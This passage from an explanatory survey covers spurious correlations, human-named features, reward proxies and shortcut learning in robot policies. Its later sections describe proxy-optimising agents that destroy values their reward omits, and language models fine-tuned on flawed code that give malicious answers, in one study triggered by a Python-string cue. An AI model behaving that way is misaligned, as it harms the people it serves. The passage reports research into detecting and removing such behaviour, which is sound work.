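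The benefit also depends on the amount of training data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports tests with handwritten digits in misleading colours. With 500 training images, accuracy on shifted test images was 82.0% when the colour was removed and 69.0% with ordinary training. With 2,000 images, the figures were 93.0% and 90.0%. Ordinary training can catch up only if the colour doesn't match the right answer in some of the training images.

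Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) applied knowledge of nuisances to real data in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*. An augmentation is an altered copy of a training example, like DFA's recoloured demonstrations. Their augmentations are targeted, meaning they randomise the nuisance but preserve useful features.

One of Gao and colleagues' tasks is to identify animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Each camera has a fixed background, so a model can learn to associate a particular pair of trees with a species. But the background also shows the habitat, which helps identify the animal, since elephants live on the Kenyan savanna and not in Guatemalan forests. Gao and colleagues therefore cut out each animal and pasted it only onto backgrounds from other cameras that had photographed the same species. In a second task, recognising birds by their calls, they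 mixed calls only with background noise from the same region.

The table gives macro F1 scores on new cameras and microphones. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species, then averages the results across species.

| Training | Animals | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Backgrounds from anywhere | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Backgrounds that preserve the habitat | 36.5 | 37.8 |

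Even the crude version, which treats the whole background as irrelevant, helped a lot, but in the bird task it gained only about 60% as much as the careful version. A third task, detecting tumours in tissue slides, had the largest improvement. Each hospital stains its slides slightly differently, and randomising the stain colours raised accuracy at new hospitals to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best competing method.

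Gao and colleagues also explain mathematically why the number of cameras matters more than the number of photographs. In their linear model, let C be the extra error of a model that ignores everything that varies between locations. With D training locations and p such features, where D is less than p, ordinary training has an expected extra error of at least

C · (1 − D/p)

even with unlimited photographs from each location. Take 505 features, of which only 5 are useful, and 200 locations. The extra error is then at least 60% of C. If an augmentation randomises the 500 useless features, their bound for the same case (with the variances from their simulations) is about 7% of C. The person's knowledge replaces hundreds of additional locations.

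The gains were much smaller when training started from CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text. Targeted augmentation raised its score on animals from 43.5 to 45.5 and its accuracy on tumours from 96.0% to 97.1%. Even without the augmentation, CLIP did better than the smaller models did with it.

Experts can also help by merging features instead of removing them. Nastl and Hardt describe a study in which Nestor and colleagues (2019) trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its record system in 2008, models that used the raw entries became much less accurate. Models stayed surprisingly accurate when experts had first grouped the different entries for each bodily measurement into one clinical concept. This grouping is a state abstraction that keeps the measurement but hides how staff recorded it.

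### Evidence that people mark in text

People can also supply knowledge by marking the evidence in each training example. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, used 1,200 film reviews in which people had highlighted phrases that showed whether the reviewer liked the film. They compared two ways of using the highlights. In one, the model reads the whole review and learns to predict the highlights as an additional task. In the other, a hard mask, software learns to extract the relevant words and passes only those to the classifier.

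They also tested language inference, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The table gives results for ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, as accuracy for reviews and tweets and F1 for inference.

| Test data | No highlights | Highlights as an extra task | Extracted words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, same source | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
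| Amazon product reviews | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| Tweets | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Inference, same source | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| Inference, new sources | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |

The highlights made no real difference on film reviews from the same source but helped a great deal on Amazon and Yelp reviews, so a test on familiar data alone would not have shown their value. When highlights were an extra task, marking a quarter of the reviews raised accuracy on Yelp to 84.5%, almost the same as marking all of them.

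In language inference, the highlights hurt performance. ELECTRA lost more than four points on new sources when highlights were an extra task, and more than nine with the extracted words. The paper's abstract describes performance with and without highlights as comparable, which is roughly true of BERT, the other pretrained model, when highlights were an extra task.

Katakkar and colleagues suggest a reason. People had highlighted about 21% of the distinct words in the film reviews at least once, but about 80% of those in the inference data. A word like "amazing" signals approval almost anywhere, but in inference the same word can support opposite conclusions in different pairs of sentences, because the answer depends on how the two sentences relate.

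The highlights may even have strengthened a spurious correlation, though each may be a sensible choice by itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average word overlap between the two full sentences was 0.25 when one followed from the other and 0.16 when they contradicted each other. Among the highlighted words, the figures were 0.30 and 0.09. A model that attends to the highlights can therefore learn that shared words mean one sentence follows from the other, which is often false.

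The harm may depend on the method. Stacey and colleagues (2021) used people's explanations to guide a model's attention in language inference and reported significant improvements on familiar and new data. Katakkar and colleagues suspect that the results conflict because the studies used explanations differently, but they did not test this.

### From predictions to actions

None of these models operates in a feedback loop, where a model's outputs change its later inputs. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark that supplied Gao and colleagues' animal and tumour data, deliberately leaves such loops out. A policy, however, always operates in one. The dashboard's brake light would still predict the expert's braking on new roads, so tests like Nastl and Hardt's would have favoured keeping it, although it misleads a policy that does its own driving.

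The same problem can arise when people act on a prediction. Nastl and Hardt describe an effort to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. In the hospital data, patients with asthma were less likely to die than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model could correctly predict that these patients would survive in hospital, but a doctor who therefore sent them home would take away the treatment that had kept them alive. Removing asthma from the model's inputs would not solve this, because the model would then treat these patients as average. The model would have to predict what happens to them without intensive care.

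Whether a feature is a cause of the outcome matters more when an agent plans with a learned reward than when a model only makes predictions. High blood pressure helps predict diabetes, so a predictive model may use it. But a planner trying to lower the predicted probability of diabetes could lower blood pressure without curing anyone's diabetes. This would be a failure even if the population stayed the same. The reward model that led a robot arm to fold up and spin had a similar fault. The finding that anti-causal features improve predictions therefore does not justify including them in a reward.

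Imitation also gives the teacher an advantage that Nastl and Hardt's experts lacked, because the outcome to predict is the teacher's own action. The causes of that action are the things the teacher responded to. Teachers may not notice all of these, but they know much more about why they reached for a cup than anyone knows about why a particular person developed diabetes.

Losing useful information also harms robot policies. A hard mask that hides an obstacle harms a robot much as a feature list without vital signs harms a model of hospital deaths. There is little evidence from robots so far that human guidance helps more when conditions change, since the gaze training in GazeAct raised success by about as much in altered scenes as in familiar ones. Surveys and hospital records may still understate the value of removing a known shortcut, because most relationships in them persist at least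 partly from one region or population to another, whereas the connection between a bowl and a cup can disappear when someone tidies the kitchen.

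## What do people leave out, and can the gap be noticed?

A list of features can exclude every shortcut and still fail if it omits something the task needs. Soft masks protect only partly against such omissions, and only when the missing feature is still in the input. Sometimes people omit a feature because nobody has noticed that it matters, or because they use it but cannot name it, as when they sense that a full cup is about to spill. They also omit features that seem too obvious to mention, as some participants in DFA's pilot study did with the shape of the goal.

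A checklist helps with the obvious features, since people recognise them when somebody asks. It cannot include a feature that nobody has noticed.

### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

The grading of knee X-rays is a measured case in which experts' features left something out. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee on the 0-to-4 Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which comes from decades-old work on white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from factors outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside the knee that the grade does not capture.

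Researchers trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee, on a scale of 0 to 100. The data came from 4,172 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers used data from 2,877 of them to develop the network and from the other 1,295 to test it. Because the network's main target was the patient's own report, it could use anything in the image that helped predict pain.

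The researchers then calculated how much of the difference in pain between patient groups remained after adjusting for disease severity, measured once by the standard grade and once by the network's prediction.

| Groups compared | Difference in pain score | Share the grade accounts for | Share the network accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
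| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

For the racial gap, the 95% confidence intervals are 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The network's predictions still explained pain better than the grades did when the researchers sorted them into five levels of the same sizes, which means its advantage did not come only from making finer distinctions than a five-level scale. The network also predicted pain better than the grade within each racial group, so it had not simply learned to recognise a patient's race from the X-ray.

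The training patients mattered too. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse groups. The network could therefore learn some of the missing signs from other patients' knees, but it learned more from a diverse group. A scale based on one population may have missed signs for the same reason.

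The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and more than half of the racial gap remained. The researchers also could not determine which features of the knee the network was using. The grade and the other features that radiologists commonly record accounted for 73% of the variation in its predictions, leaving about a quarter unexplained. The study thus found evidence that something had been left out but did not identify it, so nobody could have fixed the problem by adding a feature to a list.

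The experts' features were still useful. During training, the network had to predict the pain score and also 19 features that radiologists had recorded, including the grade. This steered it towards medically meaningful parts of the image but did not prevent it from using others. A hard mask that kept only the 19 features would have removed whatever else the network found.

The omission could affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get knee surgery. Among Black patients in the test group, 11% of knees had both severe pain and a severe grade. When the researchers replaced the grade with the network's prediction, and classed the same total number of knees as severe, the figure was 22%. They did not test whether surgery would help the additional patients.

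The gap could be noticed because somebody had recorded an outcome, the patient's pain, separately from the experts' features. For a household robot, the equivalent would be the owner's opinion of the finished job. A record of how well the robot's actions matched the chosen features would not show that a feature was missing.

### What people ignore when they plan

Radiologists had decades to look for missing signs, whereas someone who teaches a robot may have five minutes. The teacher has also usually simplified the task in their own mind before anybody asks about it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, describe this simplification as a trade-off. A person plans with a construal, a version of the task that includes only some of its causes and effects, such as being blocked by a particular piece of furniture. The value of a construal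 c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where π_c is the best plan according to the construal, U(π_c) is the utility of following that plan in the real world, and |c| is the number of causes and effects the person has to keep in mind.

Suppose the best route across a living room takes 12 steps. A person who overlooks the sofa bumps into it and needs 20 steps, while a lamp in the corner is not in anyone's way. Each step subtracts 1 from the value of a construal, and so does each object the construal includes. A construal with neither object is worth −20, one with only the sofa is worth −13, and one with both is worth −14. The person does best to think about the sofa and ignore the lamp.

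Ho and colleagues tested the model with computer mazes. In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rated their awareness of each obstacle. The ratings were higher for obstacles that the model predicted people would include. In a second set of mazes, some obstacles affected the choice of route but lay far from the best path. Afterwards, participants saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. The model predicted both their accuracy and their awareness.

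People might remember an obstacle because it caught their eye or because they passed close to it. To check this, the researchers showed the same mazes to new participants who did not have to plan. Some did an unrelated task with the pictures, and others followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. After the researchers accounted for both groups' answers, the model still helped predict what the planners remembered. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them, and the model predicted which ones they would uncover and for how long.

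This is partly encouraging for methods that ask people which details matter. People noticed distant obstacles when these affected the route, so their sense of relevance does not depend only on what is nearby. But a construal suits one particular scene. A person can safely ignore the lamp while it stands in the corner, but next week it may be in the way, and a mask has to work in scenes the person has not yet encountered. Someone who lists the relevant features just after a demonstration may list what mattered in that demonstration and have trouble remembering the rest. It would probably help to show the person several altered scenes and ask what should change in each.

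The experiments provide little evidence about features too obvious to mention. Every maze had the same black walls in the middle, but the researchers built these walls into every construal and asked participants only about the obstacles, which changed from maze to maze. The mazes also contained nothing hard to put into words.

*Attention-aware inverse planning* uses a person's behaviour to estimate what they tend to overlook. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies it to driving, where one simulated driver has a bias to ignore ice. A robot could use such an estimate to ask about details its teacher usually neglects, but only if whoever built the model had already included those details, such as the ice.

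### What happens to something the reward leaves out?

Leaving a feature out of a diagnostic model makes its predictions worse, but leaving one out of a reward can do more harm, because an agent maximising the reward may use up whatever the reward leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, compare this to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved when his food did. He presumably made no exception for food because the need for one seemed too obvious to mention.

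In their model, a state s consists of L attributes, and a person's true utility U(s) increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also increases with every attribute. No attribute i can fall below a lower bound bᵢ. The robot receives a proxy utility that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others. All these functions are continuous.

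Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state. Suppose one were higher. The robot could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy utility, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The original state would therefore not have maximised the proxy utility.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, x and y. For a household robot, x could be the amount of work it gets done and y the care it takes with the furniture. The true utility is x + y, and the limit on resources is

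2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

with neither attribute below 0. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. If the proxy counts only x, the robot reduces y to 0 and raises x to 4.25. An owner who started with 3 of each has gone from a utility of 6 to 4.25.

The loss depends on how far y can fall. The table extends the example to lower bounds below zero, which could represent broken furniture.

| Lowest possible y | Final x | Final true utility |
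|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

The robot gives up more and more of y for almost no gain in x. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem identifies the problems in which such losses have no limit. Its condition is that for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, which means closed and bounded. Roughly, a change far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u. The condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every u, a low enough bound on an omitted attribute guarantees that optimisation takes the true utility down to u or below.

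The proof extends the argument about freed resources. Compactness guarantees that, among the possible states with a utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy utility. If the omitted attribute can fall further, the robot can reduce it and raise the proxy utility further. The robot must therefore end up in states with a utility below u.

### When the theorem does not apply

Neth points out that the second theorem predicts a loss only if the lower bound is low enough. If the owner starts with 2 of each attribute and y cannot fall below 0, the robot raises the true utility from 4 to 4.25. Because of the omission, this is still lower than the utility of the best possible state.

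Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration has a similar limit. A website's value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four numbers can total at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total value of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, these rise to 7.07 each while the other two fall to 0, for a total value of 14.1. The value cannot fall without limit, because pushing diversity or well-being below 0 would make its square grow again, which uses resources instead of freeing them. Strictly speaking, the squares therefore break the theorem's assumption that cost increases with every attribute.

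An omission can also be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy includes only y. Each unit of x that the robot gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximising the proxy also maximises the true utility.

The compactness condition excludes some cases where omissions do harm. It cannot hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth rescales the true utility to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states. The robot ends up in the same poor state, but the theorem no longer applies.

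Neth therefore proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, the first theorem implies that fully optimising the proxy leaves the person worse off than at the start. The condition holds for the owner who starts with 3 of each attribute, but not for the one who starts with 2. It seems a more useful test for a household, because the owner only has to ask whether losing the omitted thing entirely would be worse than leaving everything as it is.

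All these results assume that the robot optimizes its proxy as far as resources allow, which a cloned policy does not do. If its mask omits the furniture, a cloned policy may knock over a chair by accident, but it does not optimize for speed at the furniture's expense. The theorem is more relevant to robots that plan with a learned reward.

A complete list of attributes would not remove the danger either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that increase with everything people value but weigh the attributes wrongly. They prove that if the possible values are bounded, then for any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy of this kind drives the world towards that state, however little people value it. In Neth's example, the proxy x + 0.05y includes both attributes but still leads the robot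 to reduce y to 0. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

### Updating the reward before the damage is done

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to limit the harm. One is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its present level. If the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly when the omitted ones are held there, any increase in the proxy is a real gain. But a robot can hardly hold an attribute constant if nobody has told it that the attribute exists. Research on this approach instead tries to limit the robot's overall effect on the world, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

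The other way is for the person to update the proxy regularly. At each update, the proxy should contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity,

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on attribute i. In Neth's first example, when x is 4 and y is 1, the sensitivity of y is eight times that of x, so the owner should now tell the robot about the furniture. If the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates, this guarantees an improvement as long as the most valuable attributes to include are clearly distinguishable from the rest. If the robot may waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

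Neth objects that the method needs someone to measure every attribute and how much it contributes to true utility, and people use proxies because they cannot do that. Neth proposes stopping the robot when things seem to be getting worse overall, even if nobody knows why. This could work for features that people cannot name, since an owner may dislike the result without being able to explain it. But harm can appear late or have other causes, so even this signal is unreliable. Cross and colleagues suggest limiting the optimisation, for example with a *quantilizer*, which selects from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one.

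### Can a robot notice that a feature is missing?

A person's corrections can reveal an omission. Bobu and Peng, in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, describe robots that estimate two things from a correction: what the person wants, and whether the robot's features can express it at all. As in ALGAE, the robot assumes that people favour paths with a high reward, but here the probability of a path τ is proportional to

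exp(β · R(τ))

where R is the reward according to the robot's features. The number β measures how well this reward explains the person's choices. With a high β, the person almost always chooses the path with the highest reward. With β = 0, the choices look random.

Suppose a robot carries coffee and its only feature is the length of the path, so that R = −w × length for some weight w. It can take paths of length 1, 2 or 3, and only the middle one avoids a laptop. The owner pushes the arm onto the middle path. If the robot thinks the owner prefers short paths, it expects a length of 1. If it thinks the owner prefers long ones, it expects 3. The probability of the middle path is

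1 / (1 + exp(βw) + exp(−βw))

which is never more than one third, and reaches one third only if β or w is 0. The robot's best explanation is that the owner chose at random. This is a sign that a feature may be missing, because a reward that included the distance to the laptop could make the same choice almost certain.

The robot can then ignore the correction, learn from it only in proportion to its confidence, or stop and ask for help. Robots that use neural networks can get a similar warning by comparing several networks trained in the same way. If their outputs differ in a situation, the situation is probably unlike the ones in training.

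One correction is weak evidence, since the owner may have pushed the arm clumsily. If the owner were choosing at random, five identical corrections would have only a 1 in 243 chance of occurring. But a robot that has to react immediately cannot wait for five corrections. Bobu and Peng consider telling a missing feature from human error an open problem. A robot may also have the right feature but have learned it badly, in which case it needs more data about that feature rather than a new feature.

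A missing feature is hardest to notice when an existing feature can explain the person's choices. If only the longest path avoids the laptop and the owner chooses it, the robot can conclude with high confidence that the owner likes long paths. It then has no reason to ask a question, and if the laptop later moves, the robot may take a long path directly over the laptop. Bobu and Peng call this *feature confusion*, and expect it to be most common in robots whose features can explain almost anything. They suggest gathering more varied human input until no wrong explanation fits all of it. For example, a single correction towards a short path when the laptop is elsewhere would rule out a preference for long ones. The cup and the bowl pose the same problem.

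PLGA and ALGAE also look for behaviour that the current features cannot explain, but they ask a language model to name the missing feature. This doesn't help if the feature has no convenient name.

### Teaching a feature without naming it

In *feature expansive reward learning*, the person demonstrates the missing feature. They guide the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for instance from above the laptop to the far end of the table. Bobu and Peng call this movement a *feature trace*. The person doesn't have to name the feature or give it a number, which helps because people are imprecise when they assign numbers to states.

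If the feature gets weaker along the whole trace, each state should have a higher feature value than every later one, so a trace of 20 states gives 190 ordered pairs. A neural network can learn to compute the feature from these pairs. The robot then adds the network to its list of features and uses demonstrations or corrections to learn how much weight to give the new feature.

Bobu and Peng report that feature traces produced more robust rewards that generalised better, with far less human effort. They attribute the advantage to teaching what matters separately from how to do the task. Ordinary demonstrations mix the two, so the robot has to infer the feature.

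A trace can contain a spurious correlation of its own. If the person always lifts the arm while moving it away from the laptop, height changes with distance, and the network could learn either. The person needs to give several traces that vary height independently of distance. The traces also have to cover enough of the robot's workspace, or the learned feature may be wrong in places they didn't reach.

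Traces are most useful for things that people can recognise but not describe. They also work for obvious features once a mistake has reminded the person of them. They would not have helped the radiologists, who did not know what the missing sign was and so could not have moved from a knee that had it to one that did not.

### Do language models fill the gaps or repeat them?

A language model might list features that a person forgot. In the LGA experiments, GPT-4 listed a letter that the researchers had missed, but it also made omissions of its own. Those tests could not reveal a feature that both had overlooked.

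The 2025 recall figures for Masked IRL show that a language model can recover most of what a vague instruction leaves out. However, the researchers had chosen which features could matter and scored the masks against that choice, so a consideration missing from the simulation could not count as an omission.

The benefit of combining a person's list of features with a model's depends mostly on whether they overlook the same ones. Suppose a person and a language model each miss 20% of the features a task needs. A list of every feature that either one names misses only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but still misses 20% if they overlook exactly the same features. Neither the LGA experiments nor the Masked IRL ones measured this overlap. Researchers could measure it by asking people and models for separate lists, then varying many other features of the scene to find out which ones affect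 the outcome.

Whether the gap can be noticed probably depends on why people left the feature out. LGA asked GPT-4 about each object type and colour separately, so none could go unmentioned just because it was obvious. Language models are likely to be less helpful with features that people use but cannot describe, because the models learn mostly from descriptions. A model trained on the medical literature on knee X-rays has little basis for naming a sign that no radiologist has ever described. The network that detected such signs had learned from the X-rays themselves and from patients' reports of pain.

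## Do large pretrained models still need people to name the relevant features?

The cup robot fails because the bowl stood beside the cup in every demonstration. A million demonstrations from many laboratories would probably include some with the bowl elsewhere. A large model trained on all of them might then learn which features matter without relying on a person's list, which could omit some.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, set out this view before testing it. Image and language models improved steadily as developers added data and parameters, and they began to generalise in ways nobody had trained for. Robotics researchers expect the same trend, and hope that enough web and robot data will produce a general-purpose policy that handles new tasks and surroundings. Some results from other fields support this expectation. CLIP recognised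 animals at new camera sites better than smaller models did, even though only the smaller models had help from nuisances that people had named. The network trained on patients' pain used signs in knee X-rays that the standard grade missed.

The robot learns nothing new from a thousand more demonstrations with the bowl beside the cup, so whether extra data helps depends on what varies in it.

### A million demonstrations from separate laboratories

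Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of robot recordings used for pretraining, contains over a million episodes. Xing and colleagues instructed three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three consistently went to pick up a can of cola instead. The spoon task comes from one part of the collection and the cola task from another. The policies had apparently learned to recognise a setting and do what robots usually did there, regardless of the instruction.

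The collection makes this easy because each laboratory recorded its own tasks in its own rooms with its own cameras. Xing and colleagues found that the collection's parts are far less varied than ordinary image collections and barely overlap.

They also explain mathematically why this matters. Let u be a relevant factor, such as an object's position, and v an irrelevant one, such as the camera's viewpoint. Suppose two equally large datasets share no positions and no viewpoints, and that u and v are independent within each. The correlation between u and v across the combined data, measured as normalised mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

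4/(C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v in the two datasets, in bits. With one position and one viewpoint in each dataset, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. With four equally common positions and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the correlation is 1/3.

The measure falls only because there is now more to know about each scene. The viewpoint still reveals which dataset a scene comes from, and therefore which four positions are possible. To remove that clue, the datasets must overlap.

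Xing and colleagues give a second formula for overlapping datasets, but it counts a value as shared even if it is rare in one of them. Suppose one laboratory puts the object on the left in 99% of its recordings and uses the left camera in 99%, while another does the reverse. Every position and viewpoint then occurs in both datasets, so the formula gives a correlation of zero, when the actual value is 0.86. A few stray recordings protect much less than the formula implies.

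### When does more variety help?

Xing and colleagues trained policies in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. During training, one group of object positions always appeared from one range of viewpoints, and another group from a different range. They then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. When there was too little variety within each group, or the viewpoint ranges were too far apart, every policy failed completely on the swapped scenes, even π₀, which had already trained on large robot datasets. More variety within each group, or a smaller distance between the groups, weakened the shortcut and allowed some success.

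Adding variety made things worse when each task had its own viewpoint. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 in this way, the success rate of MiniVLA, a smaller policy, fell to zero on the swapped scenes, because each viewpoint now identified the task and so provided a better shortcut.

The researchers fine-tuned π₀ (trained it further) on a real robot arm with two objects, each filmed from a different viewpoint. They then swapped the viewpoints and tried two repairs. The shortcut score is a human rating of how strongly the policy tended to do the wrong task because of the viewpoint.

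| Training data | Shortcut score | Success after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| Plus computer-generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The new recordings of the third object never showed the original two objects from the swapped viewpoints, but the policy still learned from them that the viewpoint does not determine the task.

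Varied data repaired the shortcut, but somebody had to know what to vary. Filming a third object from both viewpoints conveys the same information as telling the robot that the viewpoint is irrelevant. Xing and colleagues point out that the developers of π₀.₅ and Gemini Robotics, two leading policies, largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and used datasets in which they fixed some factors and systematically varied others. People still judged which features were relevant, but they did so when collecting the data instead of through a mask. The study does not establish which shortcuts policies learn from the full million episodes, or whether its repairs would work at that scale.

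### How far does success fall in altered scenes?

*See What Matters* (2026) points out that standard LIBERO scores are now so high that they can hide such weaknesses. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) therefore provides 10,030 altered versions of the tasks, which vary the object layout, camera viewpoint, robot's starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background and sensor noise.

*RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a recent policy, ABot-M0, succeeded in 96.75% of the standard tests and, without further training, in 80.03% of the altered ones. The drop is substantial but far from the total failure in the swapped-viewpoint experiments. Most of these alterations make a scene unfamiliar without making a learned cue misleading, so they measure general robustness rather than reliance on shortcuts.

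*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) breaks down the success of GR00T-N1.7, another recent general-purpose policy, by the type and severity of the change:

| Change | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 63.0% | 46.0% | 29.0% |
| Noise in the measured position of the gripper | 59.5% | 33.5% | 16.5% |
| Typing errors in the instruction | 61.0% | 56.0% | 42.5% |
| Instruction reworded | 61.5% | 62.0% | 61.0% |
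| Irrelevant objects added | 72.0% | 78.5% | 81.5% |

Extra objects did not reduce this policy's success, which rose as the disturbance became more severe. The reason is unclear. In MolmoSpaces-CommonSense, by contrast, clutter around the target more than halved success, so one benchmark is not enough to determine whether large policies are still vulnerable to distracting objects.

Listing the relevant objects would do little to prevent the largest drops in the table. Moving the camera changes how every relevant object looks, and a mask can't remove the effect of the viewpoint from an image. The robot also needs the position of its own gripper, even when the measurement is noisy.

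### Painting out distractions while the robot works

Where clutter does cause failures, software can remove it from the camera image without retraining the policy. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, present a method called BYOVLA, which works in three steps:

1. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, receives the instruction and the first camera image and lists the irrelevant objects and backgrounds. Other software outlines them.
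2. The software blurs one irrelevant object at a time and compares the policy's planned movements with and without the blur. For backgrounds, it adds random noise instead.
3. If the planned movement changes by more than 2 millimetres for an object, or 1 millimetre for a background, the software paints the object out or recolours the background. It leaves everything else alone.

Hancock and colleagues tried this in a toy kitchen with Octo, an earlier general-purpose policy. Octo put a carrot on a plate in 67% of attempts in the original scene. Adding five irrelevant objects lowered its success rate by 40%, and BYOVLA restored it to about its original level. Painting out every irrelevant object, including those that did not affect the policy, did not restore it. The researchers suggest that Octo's training scenes contained such objects, so an image with all of them painted out resembled the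 training data less.

A larger policy, OpenVLA, put an eggplant in a pot on every attempt without distractions and on 60% of attempts with them. Both BYOVLA and painting out everything recovered 20 to 25 percentage points. GPT-4o often missed the pot lids on the stove, which may explain why the recovery was incomplete, though a newer model might find them. The tests were also small. OpenVLA had 15 attempts per method, so one attempt changes the success rate by almost seven points.

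The sensitivity test has a drawback when the list wrongly omits a feature, because the software removes that feature if the policy relies on it. Suppose GPT-4o marks a laptop as irrelevant, but the policy has learned to steer around it. Blurring the laptop changes the planned movement, so the software paints it out. If the policy had ignored the laptop, the software would have left it in the picture.

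BYOVLA also cannot correct a policy that has learned the wrong rule, such as going to the bowl. It helps a policy that has learned the right target but performs worse when there are visual distractions. The method assumes that the scene stays still, and Hancock and colleagues had to do trial runs in their kitchen to set its threshold.

### Unwanted traits in language models

Large language models can also learn an unwanted behaviour alongside the right one. For example, a model fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws may start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

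*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains the broad misalignment as a spurious correlation. The code in the original experiment came from a model told to write flawed code as if it were hiding bad intentions. Every example therefore combined the task with a malicious persona, just as every demonstration combined the cup with the bowl. When the request presented the same flawed code as teaching material, the broad misalignment did not appear in the original tests.

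By the argument from scale, adding ordinary examples should help. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed flawed code with helpful conversations. When 20% of the training data was flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions. When the instructions also required the answer to be a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. The model had learned from the helpful conversations to behave well in conversations, but it still associated code with malice. Training on 10,000 helpful examples *after* the flawed code worked much better. The rate with the Python cue was then 0.41%, although that was still about ten times the rate without it.

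Two other methods rely on a description of the unwanted trait. One removes the trait from the model's internal state during fine-tuning, and the other adds the description to the training prompt.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

A language model represents a piece of text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. A concept such as malice may correspond to a direction in the space of activations, a particular combination of numbers that grows when the concept is present. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes such directions during training:

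1. Fine-tune the model normally, compare its activations before and after, and find the main directions in which they differ. Another version uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features.
2. Have a person or a language model read the passages that activate each direction most strongly, and mark the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
3. Fine-tune the original model again with those directions removed.
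4. Restore the directions when training is over.

If h is the list of activations and the columns of Q are the marked directions, the removal is

h ← h − QQᵀh

For example, if h = (3, 4) and Q marks the second number, the result is (3, 0). Training cannot use what the formula removes, so the model has to fit the examples in other ways.

This is a hard mask that exists only during training. The cup robot's output is u = w₁c + w₂b, where c is the cup's position and b is the bowl's. Deleting b during training gives w₁ = 1 and leaves w₂ at its starting value. Restoring b afterwards does no harm if that value is 0, but a pretrained model may already rely partly on the deleted feature. If w₂ starts at 0.2 and the cup and bowl are both at 4, the output after restoring b is 4.8 instead of 4.

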